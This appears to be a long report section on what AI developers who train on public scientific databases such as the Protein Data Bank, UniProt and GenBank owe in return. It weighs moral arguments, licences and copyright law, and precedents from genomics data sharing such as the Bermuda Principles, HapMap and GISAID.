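Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. The belt has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh believe that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, partly because it grows out of a stock of knowledge that no single firm or nation could have created. Their reasoning can be adapted to scientific data:

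1. Scientific knowledge is a common inheritance that many generations and countries built.
2. Whoever turns a common inheritance into a powerful technology should make sure that everyone benefits.
3. AI developers are doing this with public scientific data.
4. They should therefore make sure that everyone benefits, including people who supplied no data.

The case for returning value has some support in human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and René Cassin, one of its drafters, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* compares access to AI with access to public libraries. When patents and copyrights expire, the works belong to everyone, and libraries make them available to people who can't afford to buy them. On this view, an AI system trained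 on public knowledge should not be open only to paying customers.

The argument seems to apply too widely. A bicycle manufacturer also depends on centuries of metallurgy and geometry, and hardly anyone thinks it owes the whole world a benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their claim to technologies that can transform many parts of life and do enormous good. This exempts the bicycle manufacturer, but it may also exempt the developer of a narrow protein model.

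A practical argument for sharing AI's benefits with everyone, including fishers and people on remote islands, is that almost everyone contributes to AI at least indirectly and nobody can separate the contributions. This argument works better for chatbots than for AlphaFold, which was trained on Protein Data Bank entries that name the scientists who deposited them. A fishing community has a more convincing case if it appeals to solidarity, the idea that people should share because others need help. But that case doesn't depend on the training data, and neither does any claim based on distributive fairness.

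Volvo's patent is a precedent for returning value through open release. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think open release will sometimes be the wrong choice because some technologies are dangerous in the wrong hands. In those cases, developers could offer useful services instead. Open release also does little for the two billion people without internet access. Scholz and colleagues, several of whom work in poorer countries, describe more expensive reagents, slower connections and fewer chances to train in bioinformatics. A free model may not help scientists in that position much if it comes without user training or computing time.

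### Upkeep

The upkeep argument is about the future:

1. Good future models will need databases that people keep checking, correcting and extending.
2. Public money may not be enough to pay for this.
3. Developers gain from the upkeep and can afford to pay for part of it.
4. Developers should therefore help to pay.

On this argument, a company's reason to pay depends on its planned use of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), not on any debt for past use. A company founded next year that plans to train on the PDB has as much reason to pay as one that has used the archive since 2018 and has the same plans. A company that trained one model in 2019 and then left biology has no reason to pay.

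This argument also implies that the money should go to database operators, because paying for biocurators, servers and software improves the archive. Paying a crystallographer who deposited a structure in 1998 would not improve it, because the structure is already there, and neither would paying the country where someone collected a microbe twenty years ago. A developer might also pay for new experiments or for sampling neglected organisms, and some of that money could reach laboratories in the source countries, but it would pay for new data rather than compensate anyone for old data.

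*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) criticises AI developers for treating shared online resources as if they could be exploited forever without harm, even though maintaining them takes a lot of labour. Williams adds that AI can make this labour harder. People now use it to flood open-source projects, Wikipedia and paper repositories with poor submissions, and more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles appeared in 2025 alone. More bad papers would presumably also mean more work for the curators of UniProt, a protein database, because they work from the scientific literature.

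Self-interest may not be enough to make developers pay for the databases they need, which leaves a role for morality. Suppose a database needs $10 million a year and ten developers each gain $3 million a year from it. Together they gain $30 million, so the upkeep is worth paying for. But no developer will spend $10 million alone to gain $3 million, and each does best if the other nine pay. They need an agreement, or a rule, under which each pays $1 million and comes out $2 million ahead. If nine pay and the tenth uses the database without paying, the tenth is free-riding in just the way Rawls described.

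A more serious objection to the upkeep argument is that the databases may not be short of money. The evidence is mixed, and the PDB's US grants have recently gone up. Developers can also keep using old copies, or train partly on predicted structures, as DeepMind did. If governments covered the full cost of upkeep, the argument would give developers no reason to pay. Even if there were a shortfall, it would give a company with $10 billion in profits no reason to pay more than the databases need.

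### The data are not used up

Many companies can train AI on the same PDB file without changing it. In this respect, AI training differs from the enclosure of England's common land, Williams's main comparison. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners fenced off fields where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood, and the villagers lost the use of them. Williams accepts that, in a limited view, AI leaves the existing commons untouched. It is hard to see who could complain if no one has lost anything.

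Claims of exploitation are harder to defend when contributors lose nothing, because they then depend entirely on a hypothetical fair deal or an earlier wrong. The absence of loss matters less for arguments from fair play. Simmons imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members ignored the ban. A member who waters his lawn anyway harms nobody, yet he takes advantage of everyone who complies. Arguments from contribution don't depend on loss either. A novelist can deserve royalties even though reading a novel doesn't use it up.

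The data files may last, but their upkeep takes time, and a biocurator who spends an afternoon on one structure can't spend it on another. Model weights, like data, aren't used up by use, so a developer who says that taking the data left nobody worse off has to admit that other people could use its weights without depleting them. Releasing the weights could still reduce the developer's sales, and there may be safety reasons to keep some models closed. But the fact that information can be shared without running out is, if anything, a reason to favour open models.

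### Taxpayers have already paid

The public got the open archive it paid for, and companies are part of the public that may use it. They give something back through jobs, products and taxes. At the US federal rate of 21 per cent, a company with $1 billion in taxable profit pays $210 million in tax, which is 28 times the 2023 budget of the PDB's US data centre.

Governments have made a similar case about genetic sequences. Akpoviri and colleagues report that in 2018 negotiations the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea described open public databases as an important means of benefit-sharing in their own right. Scholz and colleagues point out that every country both provides and uses sequence data.

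Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that technology companies pay back a good deal in salaries, taxes and purchases, but they doubt that this fairly repays everyone who contributed. Taxpayers abroad, for instance, get none of the tax. The objection that companies already repay the public through taxes still has some force in a company's home country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Simmons's remark that people commonly regard public benefits as "purchased (with taxes) from a central authority" rather than accepted from their fellow citizens. An American company that pays its American taxes could reasonably say this about the American share of the archive's funding. The argument would be weaker for the British and Japanese shares, or if the company had moved its profits to a tax haven.

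Williams considers a comparison between AI companies and fertiliser companies, which also sell something that makes other people's work more productive. He replies that scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the sellers of AI hope to make fortunes. That explains some of the resentment, but farmers don't usually think a fertiliser company owes them money because it is rich. A better reply is that AI companies use scholars' work to make their product, whereas fertiliser companies don't make theirs out of farmers' crops.

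For database upkeep, the objection depends on how governments spend the tax revenue. If they spend enough of it on databases, developers have in effect paid for the upkeep. Otherwise, biocurators' salaries still need funding, however much tax developers paid.

### Depositors knew that companies would use the data

Drug companies were using the PDB long before AlphaFold, and the archive's terms allow it. Structure prediction was also a familiar use, as the CASP prediction experiment has run since 1994. A scientist who deposited a structure in 2010 could therefore expect companies to profit from it and researchers to test prediction methods on it.

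One reply is that people who shared their work could not have foreseen how much AI would make of it. The Prindle Institute calls it short-sighted to infer consent from people putting their work online, because generative AI is so new. *Predictive models and the changing value of data*, a newsletter essay, argues that predictions from sequences like AlphaFold's were unimaginable when the Convention on Biological Diversity came into force in 1993, and even in 2014, when the Nagoya Protocol added detailed rules on consent and benefit-sharing. People judged the value of a sequence by what they could do with it at the time.

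That may be a good reason for governments to renegotiate a treaty. It is a weaker reason to pay depositors, because a gift is normally still a gift when it turns out to be worth more than the giver thought. Someone who gives away an old painting can't demand a share when it sells for a million dollars. The reply also doesn't cover anyone who has deposited a structure since AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2021, because they have had the chance to know what developers do with the archive. The depositors' best answer is that journals and funders required them to deposit, which left them little choice, but this is a complaint against the journals and funders more than against DeepMind.

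Depositors can only consent for themselves, however. The patient, community or country that a sample came from usually didn't put the sequence in the database, and may not have known that anyone would. Permission also doesn't settle every question of fairness. A host who tells a guest to help himself to anything in the kitchen might still expect him to do some of the washing-up if he eats there every day. So the case for supporting the operators mostly still holds, even if individual depositors can claim very little.

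### Whom each argument supports

Database operators have the most widely supported claim to a share of the value, because the arguments from fair play, upkeep and the collective version of contribution all support it. Source countries and communities have to rely mainly on the argument from exploitation, or on the argument from solidarity if they are poor.

| Argument | Claimants it best supports | Form of return | Main weakness |
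|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play | Operators, depositors and funders who keep the scheme going | A share of running costs; deposits of the developer's own data | No agreed fair share, and it applies to drug companies too |
| Exploitation or unjust enrichment | People, communities and countries that others wronged in obtaining samples | Money or other terms that they agree to | No agreed fair price, and the data are hard to trace |
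| Contribution | Depositors and biocurators as a group | Public credit; a payment to the field | No clear way to divide the value, and depositors released the data freely |
| Common heritage and solidarity | Everyone, especially people without access | Open models, affordable products, training and computing time | The duty would be the same without public training data |
| Upkeep | Database operators | Regular funding, staff or computing | It applies only where public funding falls short |

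## What licences and copyright law now require of AI developers

A developer who rejects all these moral arguments still has to follow the databases' terms and the law. A company may train on the whole Protein Data Bank (PDB) and sell the model without crediting anyone. The *Usage Policy* of wwPDB, the partnership of data centres that runs the archive, releases the data files under CC0, a public domain dedication, and encourages users to credit the scientists behind a structure "where possible".

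### What each database asks

CC0 comes from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard public licences. Anyone who applies it to their data permanently gives up their copyright and related rights in the data, as far as the law allows. It does not waive patent rights or anyone else's rights.

MGnify's protein database is also released under CC0, according to its release notes. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which hosts MGnify, prefers CC0 for its databases because it makes clear to everyone that the data are free to use. EMBL-EBI still urges people to cite their sources, as good scientific practice rather than a legal requirement.

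UniProt's terms are slightly stricter. It applies the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0) to "all copyrightable parts" of its databases. This licence allows any use, including commercial use, but people who share the material must give credit. A developer who copies UniProt to its own servers and trains a model there hasn't shared anything yet, so it doesn't have to give credit. If it then publishes its training set, it must include UniProt's notice. It is less clear whether publishing the model weights counts as sharing. Publishing a chatbot that can reproduce UniProt's protein descriptions almost word for word may count, whereas publishing a structure predictor trained on sequences alone almost certainly doesn't. In either case, a line in the model's documentation would probably satisfy the licence.

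GenBank and its European and Japanese partners use no standard licence. Their advisers set out a joint policy, which still applies, in *Nucleotide Sequence Database Policies* (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002). It commits the archives to attach no use restrictions to records and charge no fees for using or redistributing them. Users give credit by citing the original submission.

That promise covers only the archives' own conduct. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank, warns that submitters or countries of origin may claim patents, copyright or other rights in the data. NCBI says it can't give anyone unrestricted permission because it can't judge such claims. The terms of EMBL-EBI (2024) add benefit-sharing rights under biodiversity rules to these possible claims and make users responsible for respecting them. A developer who trains on these archives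 therefore has no assurance that a source country won't make a claim later.

The archives have stricter rules on traffic than on profits. NCBI tells people who run automated searches to send no more than three requests a second and to run big jobs at night or at weekends. EMBL-EBI blocks users whose requests keep others from accessing its services.

### Facts, annotations and the European database right

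Copyright would give the databases' operators little control over most of their data, even if they wanted it. It protects the way someone expresses something, but not the underlying facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that an ordinary telephone directory had no copyright, however much work had gone into compiling it. The position of an atom in a protein is a fact in the same sense. A crystallographer uses judgement in fitting a model to the measurements, but two competent laboratories should arrive at nearly the same coordinates. Determining a structure might cost $100,000, but that expense does not give the coordinates copyright protection.

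Copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of facts, and text written about them. Creative Commons explains that its licences apply to a database's contents only "if copyrightable". UniProt's credit requirement may therefore apply to its curators' descriptions of what proteins do, but not to the amino acid sequences that most protein models learn from.

A 1996 EU directive created a separate database right. A maker based in the EU who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term. Britain has its own version. In 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating the data doesn't count towards the required investment. It is debatable whether a crystallographer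 creates data or obtains them, but the biocurators' checking fits the definition well. The right therefore favours database operators over depositors, as several of the moral arguments do. But CC0 waives the right and CC BY licenses it, so it gives the operators of the PDB, MGnify's protein database and UniProt no basis for charging developers.

### Scientific papers and the fair-use cases

Copyright covers the text of scientific papers but not their findings. A developer who trains a language model on papers copies their text, and so needs either permission or a legal exception.

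The EU created two exceptions for text and data mining in 2019. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and a publisher's contract can't override this. Companies may mine works too, unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online material requires a machine-readable notice. Both exceptions also cover the database right, and neither requires the developer to pay. A publisher that wants payment has to opt out of commercial mining and then sell licences.

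In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge found in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the same month, largely because the authors who sued had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that each decision depended on its own facts.

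The first ruling from a US appeals court went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had trained a search engine for court opinions on thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of an opinion's points of law. The Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair-use defence on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called it an "ordinary copyright case" about training a competing product. The court also emphasised that Ross's tool was not generative AI, which may limit the ruling's reach.

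This case is more relevant to scientific databases than the disputes over novels are. A headnote is an editor's summary of a public court opinion, and an entry in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt, is largely a curator's summary of published papers. If headnotes have copyright, as the Third Circuit held, many Swiss-Prot descriptions probably do too. But under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be put in only a few ways, such as "binds zinc". Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong, and if so, the ruling protects short factual summaries too strongly.

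A company that trained on Swiss-Prot's descriptions to build a rival protein catalogue would be in roughly Ross's position, except that UniProt's licence allows that use. The ruling matters more for annotated databases with restrictive terms. It hardly affects a model that learns from coordinates or sequences, because copying facts doesn't require a fair-use defence.

Whether training AI on scientific papers is fair use was still unsettled in the US as of 5 November, according to Lachlan Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that considers training fair use, looks to the pending cases against OpenAI to resolve the question.

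### Disclosure rules and CC signals

A database operator can ask for something back only if it knows who used the data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, calls for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. A dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public datasets of its type, such as text or images, so a chatbot company could train on UniProt without naming it. For scraped material, the list covers the top 10 per cent of web domains by volume, or fewer for small companies. EMBL-EBI might find its domain on that list, but it would not learn which records the developer took or whether they improved the model.

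The rule also doesn't cover the models that depend most on scientific data. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A protein-structure predictor generates none of these. DeepMind did name the databases it used for AlphaFold and their download dates, but in scientific papers, where reviewers and readers expect such details.

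In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed "CC signals", short statements that data holders could attach to a collection to tell AI developers what they expect in return for using it. Every signal includes a request for credit. The holder can add one other request: support for itself, support for the wider community that the data came from, or openness of the resulting AI system. Support can be money or help in kind, and the developer is meant to set the amount in good faith, based on its use of the data and its means.

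This comes close to what the arguments from fair play and upkeep recommend. But Creative Commons designed the signals mainly as a social norm, and a database of facts under CC0 has no copyright to back them up. A company that ignored the request might lose some goodwill, but the database's operator would have no claim in court.

### If a database changed its terms tomorrow

Databases have changed their terms before, mostly to remove conditions. An old help page for a copy of the PDB said it was improper to offer any part of the archive for sale. In August 2021 the PDB replaced a later licence with CC0, as wwPDB's *PDB adopts a standard Creative Commons open source license* (2021) announced. UniProt once used a licence that prohibited distributing modified versions, according to Creative Commons' *World's largest protein database under CC BY-ND*.

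If the PDB's partners began requiring any company that trains AI on the archive to pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue towards upkeep, a developer that already had a full copy could ignore the requirement. CC0 is irrevocable, so the partners have no rights left in those files to license again. The developer could train more models on them and give copies to its competitors. The same would be true of a copy of UniProt, because CC BY is also irrevocable for those who keep to its conditions.

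The nucleotide archives' terms are slightly less clear. Under DDBJ's *Terms of Use* (2024), changed terms apply to all users of the Japanese archive's services, regardless of when they started using them. DDBJ could argue that this clause covers old downloads, but it would probably fail, because the same terms let people use the shared sequence data freely and the developer could say that its copy came from GenBank.

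Old copies are also widespread. Unity's *MGnify* page lists the December 2018 release among the AlphaFold files on a university computing cluster in Massachusetts. ENA's *Data Availability Policy* states that the archives can't control what others do with copies already distributed, even when the archives withdraw a sequence because someone submitted it without the owner's permission.

A developer who needs next year's structures is in a weaker position. The partners could require users to log in and accept a contract before downloading the new files, much as the HapMap project and the virus database GISAID have done with access agreements. Such a contract can sometimes bind users even when the data are facts that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of telephone listings on a CD-ROM, even though it assumed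 that the listings had no copyright. Other American courts have since refused to enforce some contracts that work too much like copyright, so they might not enforce payment terms.

A contract also binds only the people who accept it. If a subscriber leaked the new files, the partners could sue the subscriber, but a developer who found the files online might owe nothing under American law. In Europe, the database right could fill part of this gap if an EU-based partner had made the necessary investment and not waived the right.

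The partners would have little leverage at first. A year's depositions add only about 8 per cent to the archive, so a developer who refused to pay would miss little. AlphaFold 2 did well in 2020 with training structures that were at least two years old. The missing data would matter more over time, particularly for kinds of molecules that laboratories had only just begun to solve. All the partners would also have to act together, since a developer could otherwise download the new structures from any centre that still gave them away.

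### How much room the law leaves for a duty to give back

Current law requires AI developers to return very little value. A developer must credit UniProt when it shares protected material, and must respect any claim that a source country can prove. It may give more voluntarily, but database operators are less free to demand more, especially in the EU.

Klünker and Richter examine the EU's 2019 Open Data Directive, which lets others reuse publicly funded research data free of charge, for commercial or non-commercial purposes, once researchers have put the data in a public repository. The directive makes allowances for legitimate commercial interests and existing intellectual property, but it is doubtful that a European repository could legally charge AI companies for such data. The directive may not directly bind EMBL-EBI, because it is in Britain and is part of an intergovernmental organisation.

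Conditions set by a source country tend not to reach the developer. South Africa can let a laboratory export a sample for basic research on condition that nobody uses it commercially, and can extend that condition to the sample's sequence. Unlike the laboratory, a company that later finds the sequence in GenBank has not agreed to the condition. NCBI, which runs GenBank, refuses data with restrictions on reuse, so the laboratory would have to keep such a sequence out of the database, but a careless laboratory would upload it without the condition.

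Some archives now try to catch this when data are deposited. DDBJ's *Revision of the BSI Terms of Use (Access and Benefit-Sharing)* (2026) introduced a checkbox in July for submitters to accept its terms, which include confirming that their data can be openly shared. DDBJ made the change at the request of the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, and states that it creates no obligation to pay. *Access to Digital Sequence Information DSI*, by the advocacy group Third World Network, criticises databases for failing to check the right holder's consent, allowing anonymous downloads and sharing no benefits with countries of origin. A checkbox partly addresses the complaint about consent, though it relies on the submitter's word, and it does not address the other two.

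The same countries want sequence data to stay open, which Raposo and colleagues say rules out paywalls and subscriptions. Klünker and Richter reach a compatible conclusion from EU law. They advise against licences that separate commercial from non-commercial users at download, and would attach the obligation to a later stage, such as the sale of products. A company would then owe money because of what it earned, regardless of when it downloaded the data.

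## What genomics has asked of people who use shared data

Geneticists have spent more than thirty years working out what people who use shared data owe those who produce it. Very few of their rules involve money. The rules work through grant conditions, journal practice and access agreements, so most don't depend on anyone owning the data.

In one early scheme, begun around 1990, Britain's Medical Research Council supplied gene researchers with DNA samples and access to a database, and they had to share their results in return. Its 1992 report warned that researchers who didn't cooperate would "find themselves waiting for service" and could lose their registration (quoted in Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, *The Bermuda Triangle*, 2018). Companies could use the service too, but they had to pay. The council set no deadline for sharing results, but it had some leverage because researchers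 had to come back to it for more samples.

### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full human DNA sequence, set no conditions for people who used its data. About 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996 to plan the work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had been sharing data daily while sequencing a nematode worm, proposed doing the same for human DNA. Under the rules Sulston wrote on a whiteboard, laboratories would put any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters online, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. The agreed text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, places the sequence in the public domain and requires nothing of users, including companies.

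All the duties fell on the laboratories that produced the data. They were meant to stop the largest sequencing centres from exploiting the genome before anyone else could see it, and to block patents. In the early 1990s several companies, and for a time the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew. Daily release made such sequences prior art, meaning public knowledge that can defeat a later patent claim.

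The drug company Merck paid for Waterston's team to sequence gene fragments and put them in GenBank within 48 hours. By August 1995 the team had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck got no special access to them. It wanted to prevent other companies' broad patents from getting in the way of drug development, so self-interest was enough reason to add to the public data.

The Bermuda rules had force because NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. Both made rapid release a grant condition in 1996. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release. Centres also faced peer pressure, which one American official called "punishment by public humiliation". From 1997, a centre could reserve a region of the genome for up to a year, but it could reserve only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous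 year.

Patents were harder to control. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American grantees own inventions they make with federal money, so NIH couldn't simply forbid them to apply for patents. Instead, it declared raw sequence unsuitable for patenting and said it would monitor grantees' patent filings. Maxson Jones and colleagues find that grantees seem to have complied voluntarily.

Centres did not consistently meet the goal of daily release. Some were releasing data only quarterly in 1997, and technical problems continued into 1998. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the first meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out "whether or not the machine was running properly". But the released data was still useful. Tom Maniatis, a biologist at Harvard, checked the new data every night for genes active in neurons, and researchers had published new information on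 30 disease genes before the draft genome came out.

The principles did not stop companies from using public data while keeping their own private. Myriad Genetics had a monopoly on commercial testing of two breast cancer genes in the United States, so it received almost all the American samples. *Sorry you asked?*, an article on patent law, reports that Myriad stopped sharing most of its data with public databases in 2004. This broke no Bermuda rule, because Myriad was not one of the project's sequencing centres. An AI developer that trains on the Protein Data Bank (PDB) and keeps its own structures private is in much the same position.

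### Fort Lauderdale and Toronto

Releasing data before publication created a new risk that someone other than the scientists who produced them would publish the first analysis. The Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people together in Fort Lauderdale in January 2003 to address this. Its *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) divides the responsibility among three groups. Producers should release their data immediately and publish a description of how they plan to use them. Users should cite the source and respect the producers' wish to publish the first big analysis. Funders should insist on free release and support curation, maintenance and central databases.

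The participants wanted no restrictions on use, so they left users' duties to good manners and peer review. They told producers to accept occasional bad behaviour as a "necessary risk". They also assigned the cost of upkeep to funders rather than users. That probably seemed natural when they expected users to be other scientists, many of whom depended on grants from the same funders, but it is less natural when a user is a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from a model.

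A 2009 workshop in Toronto extended early release to other large biological datasets and made the etiquette more precise. Producers could ask for a protected period, ideally no longer than a year, and only for analyses of the dataset as a whole. Suppose a laboratory releases 500 tumour genomes and announces that it will compare them all. Another team can publish on one gene in those tumours straight away, as long as it cites the source, but it should talk to the laboratory before publishing its own comparison of all 500.

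The Toronto statement relied on journal editors and reviewers to check how authors had used other people's data, and on funders to reward good behaviour. Nobody could be fined for ignoring it. Participants said that outsiders' papers had rarely affected the producers' own later publications. This is encouraging, but it comes from people who already supported early release. They also admitted that many scientists outside the main sequencing centres and funding agencies didn't know the details of the earlier policies. Engineers at an AI company seem even less likely to know them.

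### HapMap's licence against patents

The International HapMap Project, a $130 million effort launched in 2002, mapped common patterns of genetic variation using blood samples from 270 people in China, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Its organisers worried about what they called "parasitic patenting", in which a company could combine the free data with its own, patent the resulting patterns and exclude other researchers.

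To prevent it, the project made users click to accept a licence before they could see individual genotypes (the variants each person carries). Knowledge Ecology International (2025), an advocacy group that works on patents and access to medicines, reproduces the terms in a collection of such clauses. Users paid nothing and could use the data commercially. They could not patent the variants or patterns themselves, and could patent a particular use only if others could still use the data for other purposes free of charge. They could share the genotypes only with people who had also accepted the licence.

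*Synthetic Biology*, an article on shared resources in that field, explains that this last condition was meant to prevent leaks, since anyone who got the data without accepting the licence could have patented what they liked. But the condition also stopped scientists from printing individual genotypes in their papers and public databases from including them. Ensembl, a European genome browser, had to leave them out.

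The project dropped the licence in December 2004, after about two years of work. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) explained why in an announcement, *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004). The project had already released data on about a million variants, the company Perlegen had released data on 1.6 million, and new methods made it easy to derive the patterns from these data. The consortium concluded that the patterns were now too obvious to patent and that open data was sufficient protection. The announcement names no patent that the licence had stopped, so it is hard to tell how much the licence achieved.

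Some later projects with patients' data kept access agreements and made them stricter. Knowledge Ecology International quotes the terms of a Parkinson's disease partnership between US agencies, charities and drug companies. Users of its data agree not to patent discoveries they make with the data unless the partnership's committees approve an exception. Another project, the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, forbids intellectual property claims on any invention arising from its data or samples. Its terms also resemble the old British exchange of access for results, because researchers who publish analyses must make them freely available through the project's website if the journal's copyright terms allow it.

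### GISAID's access agreement

GISAID is a database of virus sequences that began with influenza. Some countries with bird flu outbreaks had been reluctant to share their data because they feared that foreign scientists would take the credit and that their own people would not get the vaccines. According to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*, Peter Bogner led a consultation on its terms with health authorities, flu researchers and commercial developers for 18 months from December 2006.

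Users have to identify themselves and accept the agreement before they get a password. Under the influenza version (GISAID, 2011), they must credit both the laboratory that obtained the virus (the originating laboratory) and the one that submitted the sequence, and make "best efforts" to collaborate with the originating laboratory and involve it in their analyses. They can't pass data to anyone who hasn't accepted the agreement or use the data in connection with another influenza database. The licence is royalty-free, and contributors acknowledge that others may use their data to develop vaccines and drugs. A vaccine maker therefore owes the originating laboratory credit and an offer to collaborate, but any duty to share vaccines or money has to come from separate treaty rules on pathogens.

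These terms seem to attract contributors. GISAID reports that 215 countries and territories contribute coronavirus sequences and that, on average, each shares about 90 per cent of its sequences only through GISAID. Some laboratories may have chosen it because others had, but they could have used GenBank, which lets anyone download data anonymously.

GISAID enforces the agreement by cutting off people's access, and this has caused most of the disputes. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives the organization's side of four cases in which it ended a user's special data feed but left their ordinary access in place. One user was an evolutionary biologist whose login details had gone to other people. Another had promised a dashboard showing only summary figures, but the site let anonymous visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses. A third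 kept collecting the data but left a dashboard out of date for long periods.

In the fourth case, GISAID doesn't describe a breach. It ended the feed because people had mostly stopped downloading the data packages the developer made from it, and it offered to produce some of the files itself. Some of those affected have said that GISAID cut them off without justification, a claim GISAID calls disinformation.

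The agreement lets GISAID suspend any user without notice and end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' warning. GISAID's own compliance board hears appeals, although a user can also go to arbitration in Germany. GISAID has also taken a broad view of the duty to collaborate. In an email about unpublished data, GISAID (2023) told a researcher that publishing an analysis before the laboratory published its own would be "scooping" and would breach the agreement. The influenza agreement lets users publish results if they give credit, and it has no clause about waiting for the laboratory to publish first.

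The ban on passing data on hinders research. According to *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals*, nobody can combine GISAID's coronavirus sequences with those in GenBank or offer public analysis tools for the whole collection. HapMap's managers faced the same problem and dropped their licence. GISAID has kept its restrictions, perhaps because its contributors want lasting credit, whereas HapMap only needed to prevent patents until enough data were public.

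### The people who gave samples

All of these rules protect scientists, laboratories or the openness of the data. The people whose blood or tissue the data came from appear in them mostly as a source.

The ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO) proposed in 2000 that companies give away 1 to 3 per cent of their annual net profit. But HUGO is a scientific society with no power over companies, and its figure never became a standard condition for using genomic data. The closest successor is probably the Cali Fund. Raposo and colleagues put the expected payment at 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue.

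The United States took a different approach with The Cancer Genome Atlas, which holds data from 11,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Under the 2025 terms that Knowledge Ecology International quotes, NIH urges users not to claim intellectual property derived directly from the data, but doesn't restrict commercial products that come from the research. The patients may benefit from better treatments, as anyone might, but those terms don't give them a share of the income.

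The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, got something back only after a lawsuit. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from tribe members, who understood it was for research on diabetes, a serious problem in the community, although the consent form was worded more broadly. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account of their origins. A tribe member found out at a doctoral presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued.

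In the 2010 settlement, the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members, an average of about $17,000 each. It also returned the remaining blood samples and promised the tribe other help, including with health and education. The complaint was about consent and dignity. No profitable product was involved, so the payment was compensation for a wrong, not a share of anyone's gains. Because the case was settled, no court decided how far researchers may go beyond the purpose people had in mind when they gave blood.

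The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are meant to prevent such cases. Under the principles, Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them and their lands and have a say in how others use that data. Researchers should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should judge possible harms by the community's values as well as their own.

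Nobody enforces the CARE principles, and they fit awkwardly with open databases. The 2024 decision that set up the Cali Fund's rules calls on databases to follow open access principles and also to consider CARE. But a community can't control the use of a record that anyone may download. Raposo and colleagues note that scientists advised against attaching instructions to individual sequences, because data pass through so many databases and tools, and that policymakers largely agreed. A community's best chance to set terms is therefore before the sequence goes into a public archive, when it can refuse the sampling or agree only if the data stay out of open databases.

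### Why so little money changed hands

Genomics did raise some money from companies, but most of it went to project organisers as fees, membership dues or gifts. Drug companies help fund the Structural Genomics Consortium, which studies proteins of medical interest and doesn't let its scientists patent the results. GISAID's funders in 2024 included Sanofi, Pfizer and GSK. These arrangements don't require a company to pay more if it earns more from the data. HUGO's proposal would have done that, but it had no means of enforcement.

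This history doesn't establish that AI developers who use open data owe nothing beyond credit. The people who met in Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale were trying to finish a genome and keep it free of patents, and charging users would have slowed them down. They weren't deciding what a company should pay after making a fortune from the results. The history is better evidence about what can be enforced. Laboratories complied when a funder could stop their grants or a database could close their accounts, but nothing comparable backed a request for a share of profits.

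### Applying these norms to AI models

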